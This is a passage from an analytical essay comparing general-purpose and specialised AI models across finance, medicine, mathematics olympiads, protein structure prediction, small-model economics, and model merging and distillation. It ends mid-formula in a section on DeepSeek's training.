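GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, all except finding names. BloombergGPT scored higher on all five than BLOOM, a general model with 176 billion parameters, so Bloomberg's financial training did help. But on the four tasks GPT-4 won, the general improvements that separated it from BLOOM raised scores more than the financial training did.

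The small models did better against GPT-4 than BloombergGPT did. The one that found names used an older statistical method, and it scored 83 when trained on agreements similar to those in the test but only 17 when trained on general text. That weakness might not matter to a company with a steady supply of one kind of document. Bloomberg also tested its model on 12 internal tasks, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025). Li and colleagues used only public datasets, so their comparison doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done on the work Bloomberg cared about most.

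### Medicine: from Med-PaLM 2 to OpenEvidence

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions and answers. Nori's group, mostly at Microsoft, tried to match it with GPT-4 by changing only the prompt. Their method, Medprompt, has GPT-4 write out its reasoning for a set of practice questions with known answers, and discards any reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. For each new question, Medprompt finds the five most similar practice questions by comparing vectors, much as Drexler proposed matching tasks with services. It adds those questions and GPT-4's reasoning to the prompt, asks GPT-4 five times with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer.

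On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. Across nine sets of medical questions, GPT-4 with fixed examples scored lower than Med-PaLM 2 on seven. With Medprompt, it scored higher on eight and tied on one, though one of those eight leads was a single question out of 500.

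Nori and colleagues emphasise that nothing in Medprompt is specific to medicine, and it raised scores in fields such as law and accounting by about as much. Still, GPT-4 had specialist material to draw on, because the practice questions were medical exam questions with answers. The result shows that a strong general model could use such material when answering, without separate medical training.

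The next generation of general models needed less help from prompts. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples in the prompt. It also scored 98.2% on 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam held after the model's training data ended, so it can't simply have memorised them.

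More recent comparisons have had different results. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found that general models beat two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in 2026. According to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions in that version, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. In realistic medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and both products scored just above 60%. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer of the first version accepted that general models may well score highly on standard tests, but thought the design was too flawed to support the paper's conclusions.

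Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence while working, and had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote each one. A system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

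This margin may overstate OpenEvidence's lead. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company generated and sent out the surveys. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. But OpenEvidence also led among physicians who had no account with it and on questions from an outside collection, where its margin on accuracy was 14.1 points. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain all of these results.

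The two studies measure different things, because an exam has an answer key, while a physician choosing between two answers also considers what is useful to know with a patient waiting. Neither study shows whether patients did better, and Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, points to a general lack of such evidence. He also describes OpenEvidence as a large language model trained on medical literature, so its success is evidence for adapting a language model to a profession, but little evidence of how an older kind of narrow program would do.

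### The mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems. Together they solved four and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. The systems relied on formal languages, which allow a program to check each step of a proof, and people first had to translate the problems into these languages.

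A year later, Gemini solved five problems and scored 35, enough for gold. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that this time DeepMind used a single model, which finished within the contest's time limit and did not need anyone to translate the problems. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), a Reuters-based report in The Express Tribune, describes both as general-purpose "reasoning" models.

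The organisers confirmed only one of these scores. Google DeepMind (2025) says that IMO coordinators graded Gemini's solutions by the same criteria as the students' and certified the result. The Sun Malaysia reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed it. OpenAI reportedly never entered the contest, according to Gizmodo, so its 35 points were its own claim. The 2024 score was not certified either, since DeepMind describes the 2025 systems as the first group to receive official grades.

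In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The gold medal threshold was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and NDTV reported that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved full marks. Xiaohongshu said that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging process, which implies that its own solutions went through that process, but this is the company's account and not a confirmation from the organisers.

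DeepMind's 2024 olympiad entry is the clearest case here of developers combining narrow systems. Each system covered part of mathematics, and together they did better than either could have done alone. A single general-purpose model overtook them within a year. But a model that can be used for many purposes may still have had a lot of extra training on olympiad problems, so a gold medal doesn't show that its mathematical skill was a by-product of training on general text such as novels and news.

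### How practice at one task helps another

One explanation for the success of general models is transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another. A single network uses many of the same weights for both tasks. Suppose a model mistranslates a sentence because it links "she" to the wrong person. Training adjusts the weights to make that error less likely, which may also improve the model's summaries, since they too depend on linking pronouns to the right people. Training a specialised translation model would leave a separate summarisation model unchanged.

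The financial tests are consistent with transfer. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT on nearly every financial task, and accuracy on one set of questions about company reports rose from 49% to 69%. OpenAI had not set out to build a financial model. But it had not published GPT-4's training data, so some of the gain may have come from training on more financial documents.

The results for o1-preview suggest that skill at reasoning transfers. Its lead on the Japanese medical exam was largest on the long questions, which usually described a patient and required several steps of reasoning. But on one practice test for the final stage of the American licensing exam, o1-preview scored 80.7%, slightly below the original GPT-4's 81.3%.

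Because tasks share weights, training on one can also make a model worse at another. Both *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) and *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) cite a 2024 study by Öncel and colleagues, in which further training on text from a field sometimes made a model worse even at predicting text from that same field. The risk was greatest when the new text differed a lot from the model's earlier training data. This may help explain why training on large numbers of medical or financial documents has been a less reliable way to build an expert model than it sounds.

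### One expensive model or many cheap ones

General models can also replace specialised ones without any transfer, because their many users share the cost of development. Drexler made a similar argument in 2019 about self-driving cars: if a company trains one driving system and installs it in *N* cars, each car bears only 1/*N* of the training cost. In his example every copy does the same job, but a general model also spreads the cost over different jobs.

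Let *F* be the cost of building a general model, *a* the cost of adapting it to one use, and *s* the cost of building a separate model for that use. For *N* uses, the general model costs *F* + *aN* and the separate models cost *sN*. The general model is cheaper when *N* is greater than *F*/(*s* − *a*).

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, a general model costs $1 billion, each adaptation of it costs $20,000, and each separate model costs $2 million. For 5,000 uses, the general model and its adaptations cost $1.1 billion, or $220,000 per use, while separate models cost $10 billion. The general model becomes cheaper at 506 uses.

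Whether the general model is cheaper depends heavily on how much each specialist costs. If a separate model costs only $100,000, then 5,000 of them cost $500 million, less than half as much as the general model, which would need more than 12,500 uses to be cheaper. Many useful models cost about this little. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a network with 100 million parameters that sorted patients' requests more accurately than two much larger language models, one general and one medical. The comparison favoured the small network, as noted in the study, because only that network had trained on the hospital's own data, but a hospital using such a network would also train it that way.

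Even so, a general model can spread to tasks that would never have justified building it. Once a developer has spent the $1 billion to build the model for more valuable uses, serving another customer only adds the cost of adapting and running it. If running costs are low enough, the developer can profitably charge that customer $50,000, undercutting the $100,000 specialised model. But small models are often cheaper to run, so buyers can't choose between the two on development costs alone.

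### Witty conversation and skilful driving

Drexler granted that a general system, such as a car that could talk, might offer both "witty conversation and skillful driving". But he thought it implausible that the best way to develop both abilities was to train a single system with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward. He expected developers to link separate components instead.

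Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has tested part of this. In October 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model they built on Gemini. EMMA takes camera images and directions and writes the car's intended path as text. When the researchers trained it on path planning, object detection and road mapping together, its results improved on all three. This is the kind of transfer Drexler doubted, though the three tasks are much closer to each other than to conversation. EMMA could process only a few images at a time, did not use radar or laser sensors, and needed a lot of computing power, which are serious limits for a driving system.

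EMMA weakens Drexler's case against a shared starting point. Gemini, which learned about the world largely from text and pictures, turned out to be a useful basis for driving, whereas Drexler had expected little benefit from training on such different material. But his literal claim was about reinforcement learning, and Gemini got most of its breadth from predicting text and other data. EMMA is also a research model, and nobody tested whether it could be witty as well as drive.

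He may still be right about the finished car. A driving system has to react in a fraction of a second, while a system that tells jokes can take longer, and a passenger gains nothing from having one network do both. Engineers could adapt one copy of a general model to drive and another to talk, then run the two specialised models separately in the car.

### Replacement rather than combination

In language and mathematics, general models mostly replaced specialised systems rather than combining with them. GPT-4 did not contain BloombergGPT or Med-PaLM 2, and it beat them on most of the tests they shared. Gemini replaced AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 without needing to pass problems to either. The change came from developers, who wanted one system they could sell for many purposes, and from buyers, who accepted it where it worked well enough.

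The best evidence against the view that general models simply replaced specialised systems is that they may have learned from those systems' output. The web contains a great deal of machine-translated text, so a language model has probably learned partly from the translation programs it replaced. A company that owns both a theorem prover and a general model can train the general model on the prover's proofs. That would be a way of combining the systems, but outsiders usually can't tell how much of it has happened.

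It is also too early to say that general models have replaced specialised ones everywhere in language. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that general models were less accurate than task-specific ones at matching medical terms to entries in standard lists, and often produced false entries. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's small Gemma 3 models, does better than much larger general models on some medical images, according to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*. In *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatric tests, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and identified specific disorders better than nearly all the general models. But it scored 81.7% on plans for managing a patient's care, against 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

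Google made MedGemma by training a general model, Gemma, to be better at medicine, and had made Med-PaLM 2 the same way. MedGemma lost little of Gemma's general ability in the process, so it is a specialist only in a loose sense. Discussions of whether narrow systems would combine usually assume the reverse order, in which specialists are assembled into a general model.

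## Specialised models that remain in use: protein structure and small language models

General models have not replaced AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding one shape by experiment takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that about 100,000 proteins had known shapes, out of billions of known sequences.

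### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

The 2021 version, AlphaFold 2, takes in a protein's sequence, related sequences from other organisms and, where available, the known shapes of a few similar proteins. The related sequences provide evidence about the protein's shape. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. AlphaFold 2 predicts the coordinates of every atom except hydrogen and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

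The developers built some geometry into the network. One part keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues and updates the entries in groups of three, because distances have to be consistent. If residue A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 5 from C, A can't be 20 from C. Another part treats each residue as a small rigid object, starts with all of them at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. The network then refines its prediction by feeding it back in as input several times.

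Jumper and colleagues say that this design lets AlphaFold learn far more efficiently from the limited number of known shapes. They also enlarged the training data. They used a trained network to predict shapes for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on those together with the experimental shapes. In CASP14, a 2020 contest to predict unpublished protein shapes, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

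Data still limit what such models can do. AlphaFold 2 became much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences. Public archives also contain few examples of proteins bound to drug molecules. IRIB News, an Iranian outlet summarising a report in *Nature*, says that a group of drug companies trained OpenFold3, an open-source model, on more than 20,000 of their own confidential structures, and that it performed much better than models trained on public data. A general model that learns mostly from the web can't have been trained on those structures.

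### General models on the same task

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four general chat models to write out the coordinates of one atom per residue for 180 proteins, without tools. They scored the answers by TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match and usually above 0.5 when the overall fold is right. For comparison, they scored random chains and ESMFold, a specialised model that works from a single sequence without looking up related ones. The columns are three test sets of 60 proteins each.

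| Model | FoldBench | CASP16 | Recent structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Random chain | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The general models did barely better than chance. Formatting doesn't explain this, since 707 of their 720 answers were readable. They do pick up some information about shape, though. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, asked models which distant residues touch in 12 proteins that had no close match among older published structures. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 37% of the time, Gemini 4 Neon 28% and Claude Opus 5.5 19%, against 2% by chance. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8%. Mungall and Joachimiak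 didn't run AlphaFold on these proteins, and 12 are too few to rank the models. Still, these results suggest that general models can extract some of the clues AlphaFold uses but can't turn them into a consistent shape.

Liu and colleagues also combined the two kinds of model in a system called Calpha, where a specialised protein model passes information about each residue to Qwen3.5-9B, a small general language model. When a user asks for a structure, Qwen passes its internal representation of the protein to SimpleFold, a specialised folding network, which produces the coordinates. Calpha scored 0.808 on the full FoldBench set, but connecting the two specialised models directly gave 0.822, and the direct version also scored higher on the other two sets. The two versions were trained differently, so the language model may not explain the whole gap. Training Qwen on proteins also reduced its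 score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.4% to 70.3%. Liu and colleagues hope that a scientist will eventually be able to improve a prediction by explaining something to the model in words, but they haven't tested this.

Developers keep building specialised successors. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Isomorphic Labs (2026), Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, says its IsoDDE system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the protein–drug combinations least like its training data. Scientific American reports that scientists building open tools have had to guess how IsoDDE works. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that researchers used ESMFold2, one of the open successors, to produce a huge public atlas of predicted structures.

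Google DeepMind has one of the strongest general models, Gemini, but still uses AlphaFold to predict protein structures. According to Yeniçağ's *Google'dan devrim niteliğinde yapay zekâ*, Google DeepMind's new enzyme-design system, AlphaProtein Novo, checks the shapes of its designs with AlphaFold 3. The company therefore seems to keep a separate protein model because it works better than a general one for this task.

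### A general agent that uses AlphaFold

*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Swanson et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes the Virtual Lab, a system that joins language models to specialised protein models. Its task was to redesign nanobodies, small antibody fragments, to bind to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. One language-model agent acted as the principal investigator and set the agenda, others acted as specialists such as an immunologist, and another looked for mistakes.

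The agents designed a pipeline that started from four known nanobodies. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, evaluated possible mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for proteins that bind to each other, predicted the resulting structures, and Rosetta, an older modelling program, refined them. The pipeline then ranked the candidates by a weighted combination of scores and produced 92 designs. In laboratory tests, a mutant of one nanobody gained the ability to bind to the JN.1 and KP.3 variants, and a mutant of another gained the ability to bind to JN.1.

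The language models provided the plan, the criticism and the links between programs, while the specialised models made predictions about proteins that the language models couldn't have made well. People built the agents and gave them the project, but the agents worked out how to combine the tools, so the decision to join a general model to AlphaFold was partly theirs. AlphaFold-Multimer had no part in that decision and was not changed by it.

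Drexler described this division of labour in 2025, with a broad model coordinating specialised ones. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent can choose which protein to submit, but its reasoning can affect the prediction only through the inputs that the folding program accepts. If the agent has read a paper suggesting that a protein changes shape when it binds to a certain molecule, it may have no way to pass that on to the program.

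### The argument for small language models

Unlike protein structure models, specialised language models usually do work that a large general model could also do. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that small models should still do most of it. They define a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

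Belcak and colleagues base their argument on how agents use language models. An agent that handles invoices may call a model thousands of times a day, nearly always to extract the same few fields or fill in the same form. Its developers write long prompts to confine a general model to this work, so most of the model's abilities go unused. Belcak and colleagues say that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion, and that developers can adapt the smaller model to a new job in a few hours of computing.

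"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" also proposes a way to move an agent's work from a large model to small ones. A company starts with a large model and records the requests its agent makes. After removing private information, it groups similar requests and trains a small model on each common group, for which 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough. It can use the large model's answers as training data, which distils a generalist into specialists, the reverse of using many specialists to train a generalist. The company keeps the large model for open conversation and difficult reasoning.

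The authors work at NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The company sells chips for models of every size, and the paper cites NVIDIA's own small models, Nemotron-H and Hymba, and its software for running models on servers and home computers. Many of the paper's comparisons also favour small models by comparing them with older large ones. For example, the paper describes SmolLM2 as matching 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, but a buyer can choose a current large model instead.

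Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could reliably handle many of the requests in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT (which imitates a software company), 40% in Open Operator (which automates workflows) and 70% in Cradle (which operates a computer through its screen). They based these estimates on what each agent does and did not replace the models and measure the results. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends the same arrangement, but it is a survey of existing results and includes no new tests.

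The financial tests by Li and colleagues are more independent, though they didn't involve agents. Small models trained for one task beat GPT-4 at sorting headlines and finding names, but did worse than GPT-4 on chains of questions, where each answer depends on earlier ones. Belcak and colleagues expect roughly this division, with small models doing well on narrow, repetitive work and worse on multi-step reasoning. The results don't show how much of an agent's work is narrow enough for small models to do well.

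### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose a company can use a general model that costs 10 cents a task or a specialist that costs 1 cent. It tries the specialist first, and routing the task and checking the answer cost another 0.2 cents. The specialist succeeds on 70% of tasks, and the other 30% go to the general model. The average cost is 1 + 0.2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.2 cents, which saves 5.8 cents a task. At that rate, a specialist that cost $58,000 to build pays for itself after a million tasks.

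If the general model's price falls to 1 cent and nothing else changes, trying the specialist first costs an average of 1 + 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5 cents, so the company would save money by using the general model for everything. Trying the specialist first saves money only if its price plus the cost of routing and checking is less than the general model's price multiplied by the specialist's success rate. With these figures, the general model has to cost more than 1.2 / 0.7, or about 1.7 cents.

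The same improvements in chips and software may also make the specialist cheaper to run. If all running costs fall tenfold, the specialist still cuts the bill by 58%, but it saves only 0.58 cents per task, so recovering the $58,000 takes ten times as many tasks.

| General model | Specialist | Routing and checking | Average cost with specialist first | Tasks needed to recover $58,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
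| 10 cents | 1 cent | 0.2 cents | 4.2 cents | 1 million |
| 1 cent | 1 cent | 0.2 cents | 1.5 cents | Never |
| 1 cent | 0.1 cents | 0.02 cents | 0.42 cents | 10 million |

A sixfold fall in the general model's price would wipe out the specialist's advantage in the first row if the specialist's own costs stayed the same. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023. By late 2024 it charged $2.50 for GPT-4o, a newer model that was generally at least as good, which is a twelvefold fall in under two years.

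The price of a finished task can fall less than the price per token, because models that reason at length may write thousands of tokens before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold and a model uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs as much as before. Routine tasks need little of this reasoning, so they should get most of the benefit of cheaper tokens. This is a disadvantage for builders of small specialised models, who are competing for those tasks.

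The calculation also assumes that the check catches every failure. If it misses one in ten, 3% of all tasks end with a wrong answer. If each wrong answer costs the company $2 to correct, the average cost per task rises from 4.2 to 9.9 cents, almost as much as using the general model, assuming that the general model makes no mistakes. Small models are therefore a safer choice where software can check the answer, such as whether an invoice's items add up to its total, than where a person would have to notice the error.

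### What happened to GPT-5's router

A company can avoid paying for failed attempts if it predicts which model a request needs. OpenAI tried this on a large scale in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned before answering. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the request, whether it needed tools, and instructions such as "think hard", and it learned from users' behaviour. When users reached their usage limits, the router sent their requests to smaller versions of the models.

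Many users disliked the launch, and some suspected OpenAI of misleading them. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed bugs in the routing, and quotes Anand Chowdhary, a software entrepreneur: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes how OpenAI then let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected most people to prefer the automatic one.

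In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short news summary, gives two reasons. The router had raised free users' use of expensive reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and fewer people were using ChatGPT each day, apparently because they preferred quick answers to better ones. Users on more expensive subscriptions kept the router. By August 2026, paying users could set how much the model thinks with a slider, and free users had a "Think" button, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

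All the models behind this router were general, so its problems aren't evidence against specialised models. They show how hard it is to choose a model for someone else. The router had to judge both how difficult a question was and how long the person was willing to wait for an answer, which often isn't clear from the question. Routing is much easier for an agent that processes invoices overnight, because its requests are similar and nobody is waiting.

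### Reasons other than price

A buyer may prefer a specialised model even when a general one is cheaper, and speed can be one reason. A small language model on the user's own device usually starts answering sooner than a model in a data centre, and it doesn't need a connection. AlphaFold 2 is also fast for its task, taking about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 residues, not counting the search for related sequences.

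Running a model locally also protects privacy. A hospital can process patients' records without sending them to another company, and a drug company can keep its unpublished structures to itself. This is more a reason to use small models than narrow ones, since a small general model can also run locally.

Reliability is a stronger reason to use specialised models. An agent's software may accept only one format and fail if a bracket is missing. Belcak and colleagues argue that a small model trained on only that format will make fewer such errors. AlphaFold gives a confidence estimate for each residue in a protein, and Jumper and colleagues found that it was a good guide to the prediction's actual accuracy. By contrast, Mungall and Joachimiak found that the general models stated false answers about proteins as confidently as correct ones.

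A narrow model should also be easier to certify. If software for measuring tumours accepts only scans and returns only measurements, a regulator can test it on a representative set of scans and approve that version. A general model accepts any request, and its developer may change it for reasons unrelated to tumours, after which the old test results may no longer apply. A hospital that runs its own small language model avoids unexpected changes because it decides when to update the model. Training the model for one task only partly solves the problem of unrestricted requests, because it still accepts any text.

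## Combining several trained models into one

Developers can also turn several specialised models into a single network, which is the closest that narrow systems come to becoming one system. Enthusiasts do this by arithmetic on the models' weights, and several AI companies do it by training one model to imitate a group of specialists. Mixture-of-experts networks are not an example, despite the name, because the parts called experts were never separate systems.

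### Adding the changes together

Fine-tuning a model for a new task changes its weights, mostly by small amounts. Suppose two developers start with the same base model, and one fine-tunes a copy for translation while the other fine-tunes a copy for summaries. Subtracting the base model's weights from each copy's weights gives two lists of changes. Adding both lists to the base gives a merged model. For *n* specialists, the formula is

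*W* = *B* + *λ*(*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₙ)

where *W* is the merged weights, *B* is the base weights, each *C* is one specialist's changes, and *λ* is a scaling factor. The developer usually chooses *λ* by trying several values and testing the results. The merged model is the same size as one specialist, so it costs no more to run.

Suppose a base model has only two weights, 0.5 and 0.2, and *λ* is 1. If fine-tuning raises the first weight by 0.3 in the translation copy and lowers the second by 0.3 in the summary copy, the merged weights are 0.8 and −0.1, which include both changes in full. If fine-tuning instead lowers the *first* weight by 0.3 in the summary copy, the two changes cancel, and the merged model is identical to the base model.

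In a real model, the changes overlap only partly. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned copies of CLIP, an image model, on eight tasks ranging from traffic signs to satellite photographs. Merging two copies kept an average of 98.9% of the separate copies' accuracy, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. For most pairs of tasks, the two lists of changes had a cosine similarity close to zero, so overall they hardly reinforced or opposed each other. The main exceptions were similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers.

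The same arithmetic can produce a skill that no specialist was trained for. Ilharco's group wanted a model to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive without using any labelled Yelp reviews. They took the changes from a model trained to judge Amazon reviews, added the changes from learning Yelp's style of writing and subtracted those from learning Amazon's. This raised a small language model's accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for one trained on labelled Yelp reviews. The gain was small because the Amazon specialist already judged most Yelp reviews correctly.

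Nobody has fully explained why adding weights adds skills. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that the internal signals of a merged model are roughly the sum of the signals in the two models it was made from, but left open why this lets one network do both tasks. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that weights also interact, so merging can produce behaviour that the arithmetic doesn't predict.

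Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, tried to reduce the damage from conflicting changes. Their method first keeps only the largest changes in each specialist, typically the top 20%, and resets the rest. They found that a specialist works about as well with only those changes. For each weight, the method then compares the total size of the increases with that of the decreases and averages only the changes on the larger side. If three specialists change a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.1, the method discards the −0.1 and averages the other two to get +0.4, whereas a plain average of all three would be about +0.23.

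TIES improved the merged model but left it well below the separate specialists. On T5-large, a language model, the specialists averaged 88.8, and a single model trained on the data for all the tasks scored 88.1. Averaging the specialists' weights gave 59.6, adding their changes gave 73.3, and TIES gave 76.9. Joint training was therefore much better for anyone with the necessary data and computing power. On a smaller T5 model, with no test data for adjusting the settings, TIES scored 69.7, while simply adding the changes scored 73.2.

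### Why the models need a common base

Weight merging usually fails for separately trained models, even if they have the same design and do the same task, because a network's internal units can be in any order.

Averaging the weights of two tiny networks that both calculate *a* − *b* correctly can produce a network that doesn't. Suppose that in the first network, unit 1 copies *a*, unit 2 copies *b*, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In the second, unit 1 copies *b*, unit 2 copies *a*, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. After averaging, each unit calculates the average of *a* and *b*. Each connection to the output was +1 in one network and −1 in the other, so it averages to zero, and the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

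Copies of one base model mostly avoid this problem because their units start in the same order, and fine-tuning rarely rearranges them. Yadav and colleagues cite experiments in which blending two separate networks caused a catastrophic loss of accuracy, while networks that shared the early part of their training could be blended without loss. Other researchers have had some success reordering one network's units to match the other's before merging, but this requires two networks of the same design. The chess player's translator, route planner and chess program have no corresponding units to match, and a conventional route planner has no weights at all.

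### Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model

Developers have to decide how much of each specialist to use, and a bad choice can ruin the result. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, automated this decision in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, so they started with one model that was good at Japanese and two that were good at mathematics in English. All three had 7 billion parameters and were fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B.

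The search adjusted only six numbers. For each of the three models, it set what share of the model's changes to keep and how heavily to weight them. An evolutionary algorithm generated a batch of settings, merged the models with each, and tested the results on 1,069 school mathematics problems in Japanese. It then generated new settings close to those that had worked best. After 1,000 trials, Akiba and colleagues kept the best merge and tested it on 250 new problems. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

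| Model | Japanese mathematics problems (%) | General Japanese tests (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese specialist (Shisa Gamma) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics specialist (WizardMath) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Mathematics specialist (Abel) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES merge with standard settings | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| WizardMath, fine-tuned on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Merge found by evolution | 52.0 | 70.5 |

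The merged model solved some problems that none of its three source models had solved, so in a modest sense it could do more than they could. But the scoring overstates its gain in mathematical ability, because the mathematics specialists could fail a problem due to poor Japanese even if they could have solved it in English. The merge combined existing skills in Japanese and mathematics, which was still useful because a mathematics problem that mentions Japanese customs requires both.

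The merged model scored lower than the Japanese specialist, 65.7 against 72.1, on a test of whether one Japanese sentence follows from another. In a separate experiment, adding eight irrelevant models to the pool of source models reduced the mathematics score from 50.0% to 40.8%. GPT-4, which was not built specifically for Japanese mathematics, scored 78.8%.

Akiba and colleagues also tried stacking layers from different models without changing the weights, so that a word might pass through ten layers of one model and then several of another. This method alone scored 36.4%. A network that combined both methods, stacking layers from the merged model and the Japanese specialist, scored 55.2%, but this larger network had a lower average on the general Japanese tests than the merged model in the table.

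### Teaching one model from several specialists

Distillation avoids the problem of cancelling changes because it doesn't add the models' weights together. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Zhipu AI used it. Zhipu trained three expert models, one each for reasoning, acting as an agent and general conversation. It had the experts answer many requests, removed answers that were repetitive, incomplete or demonstrably wrong, and trained a single model on millions of examples. Some examples contained long reasoning and others contained none, so the finished model can work either way. OpenAI used two models and a router to offer the same choice in GPT-5.

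DeepSeek, another Chinese company, has relied on distillation more with each generation. In 2024 it transferred reasoning skill from one of its R1 models to the general model DeepSeek-V3, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For DeepSeek-V3.2, it trained experts in separate subjects and distilled them into one model, according to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026). For DeepSeek-V4, it used more than ten teacher models and changed how the student model learns from them.

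In the older method, the student learns to copy its teachers' finished answers. This works until the student makes a mistake that no teacher would have made. It then has to continue from a situation it never saw in training, and one error can lead to more. In on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4, the student writes its own answer and the teacher gives its probabilities for every next word. The student therefore gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes create.

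*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to reduce as

*L* = *w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*D*ₙ

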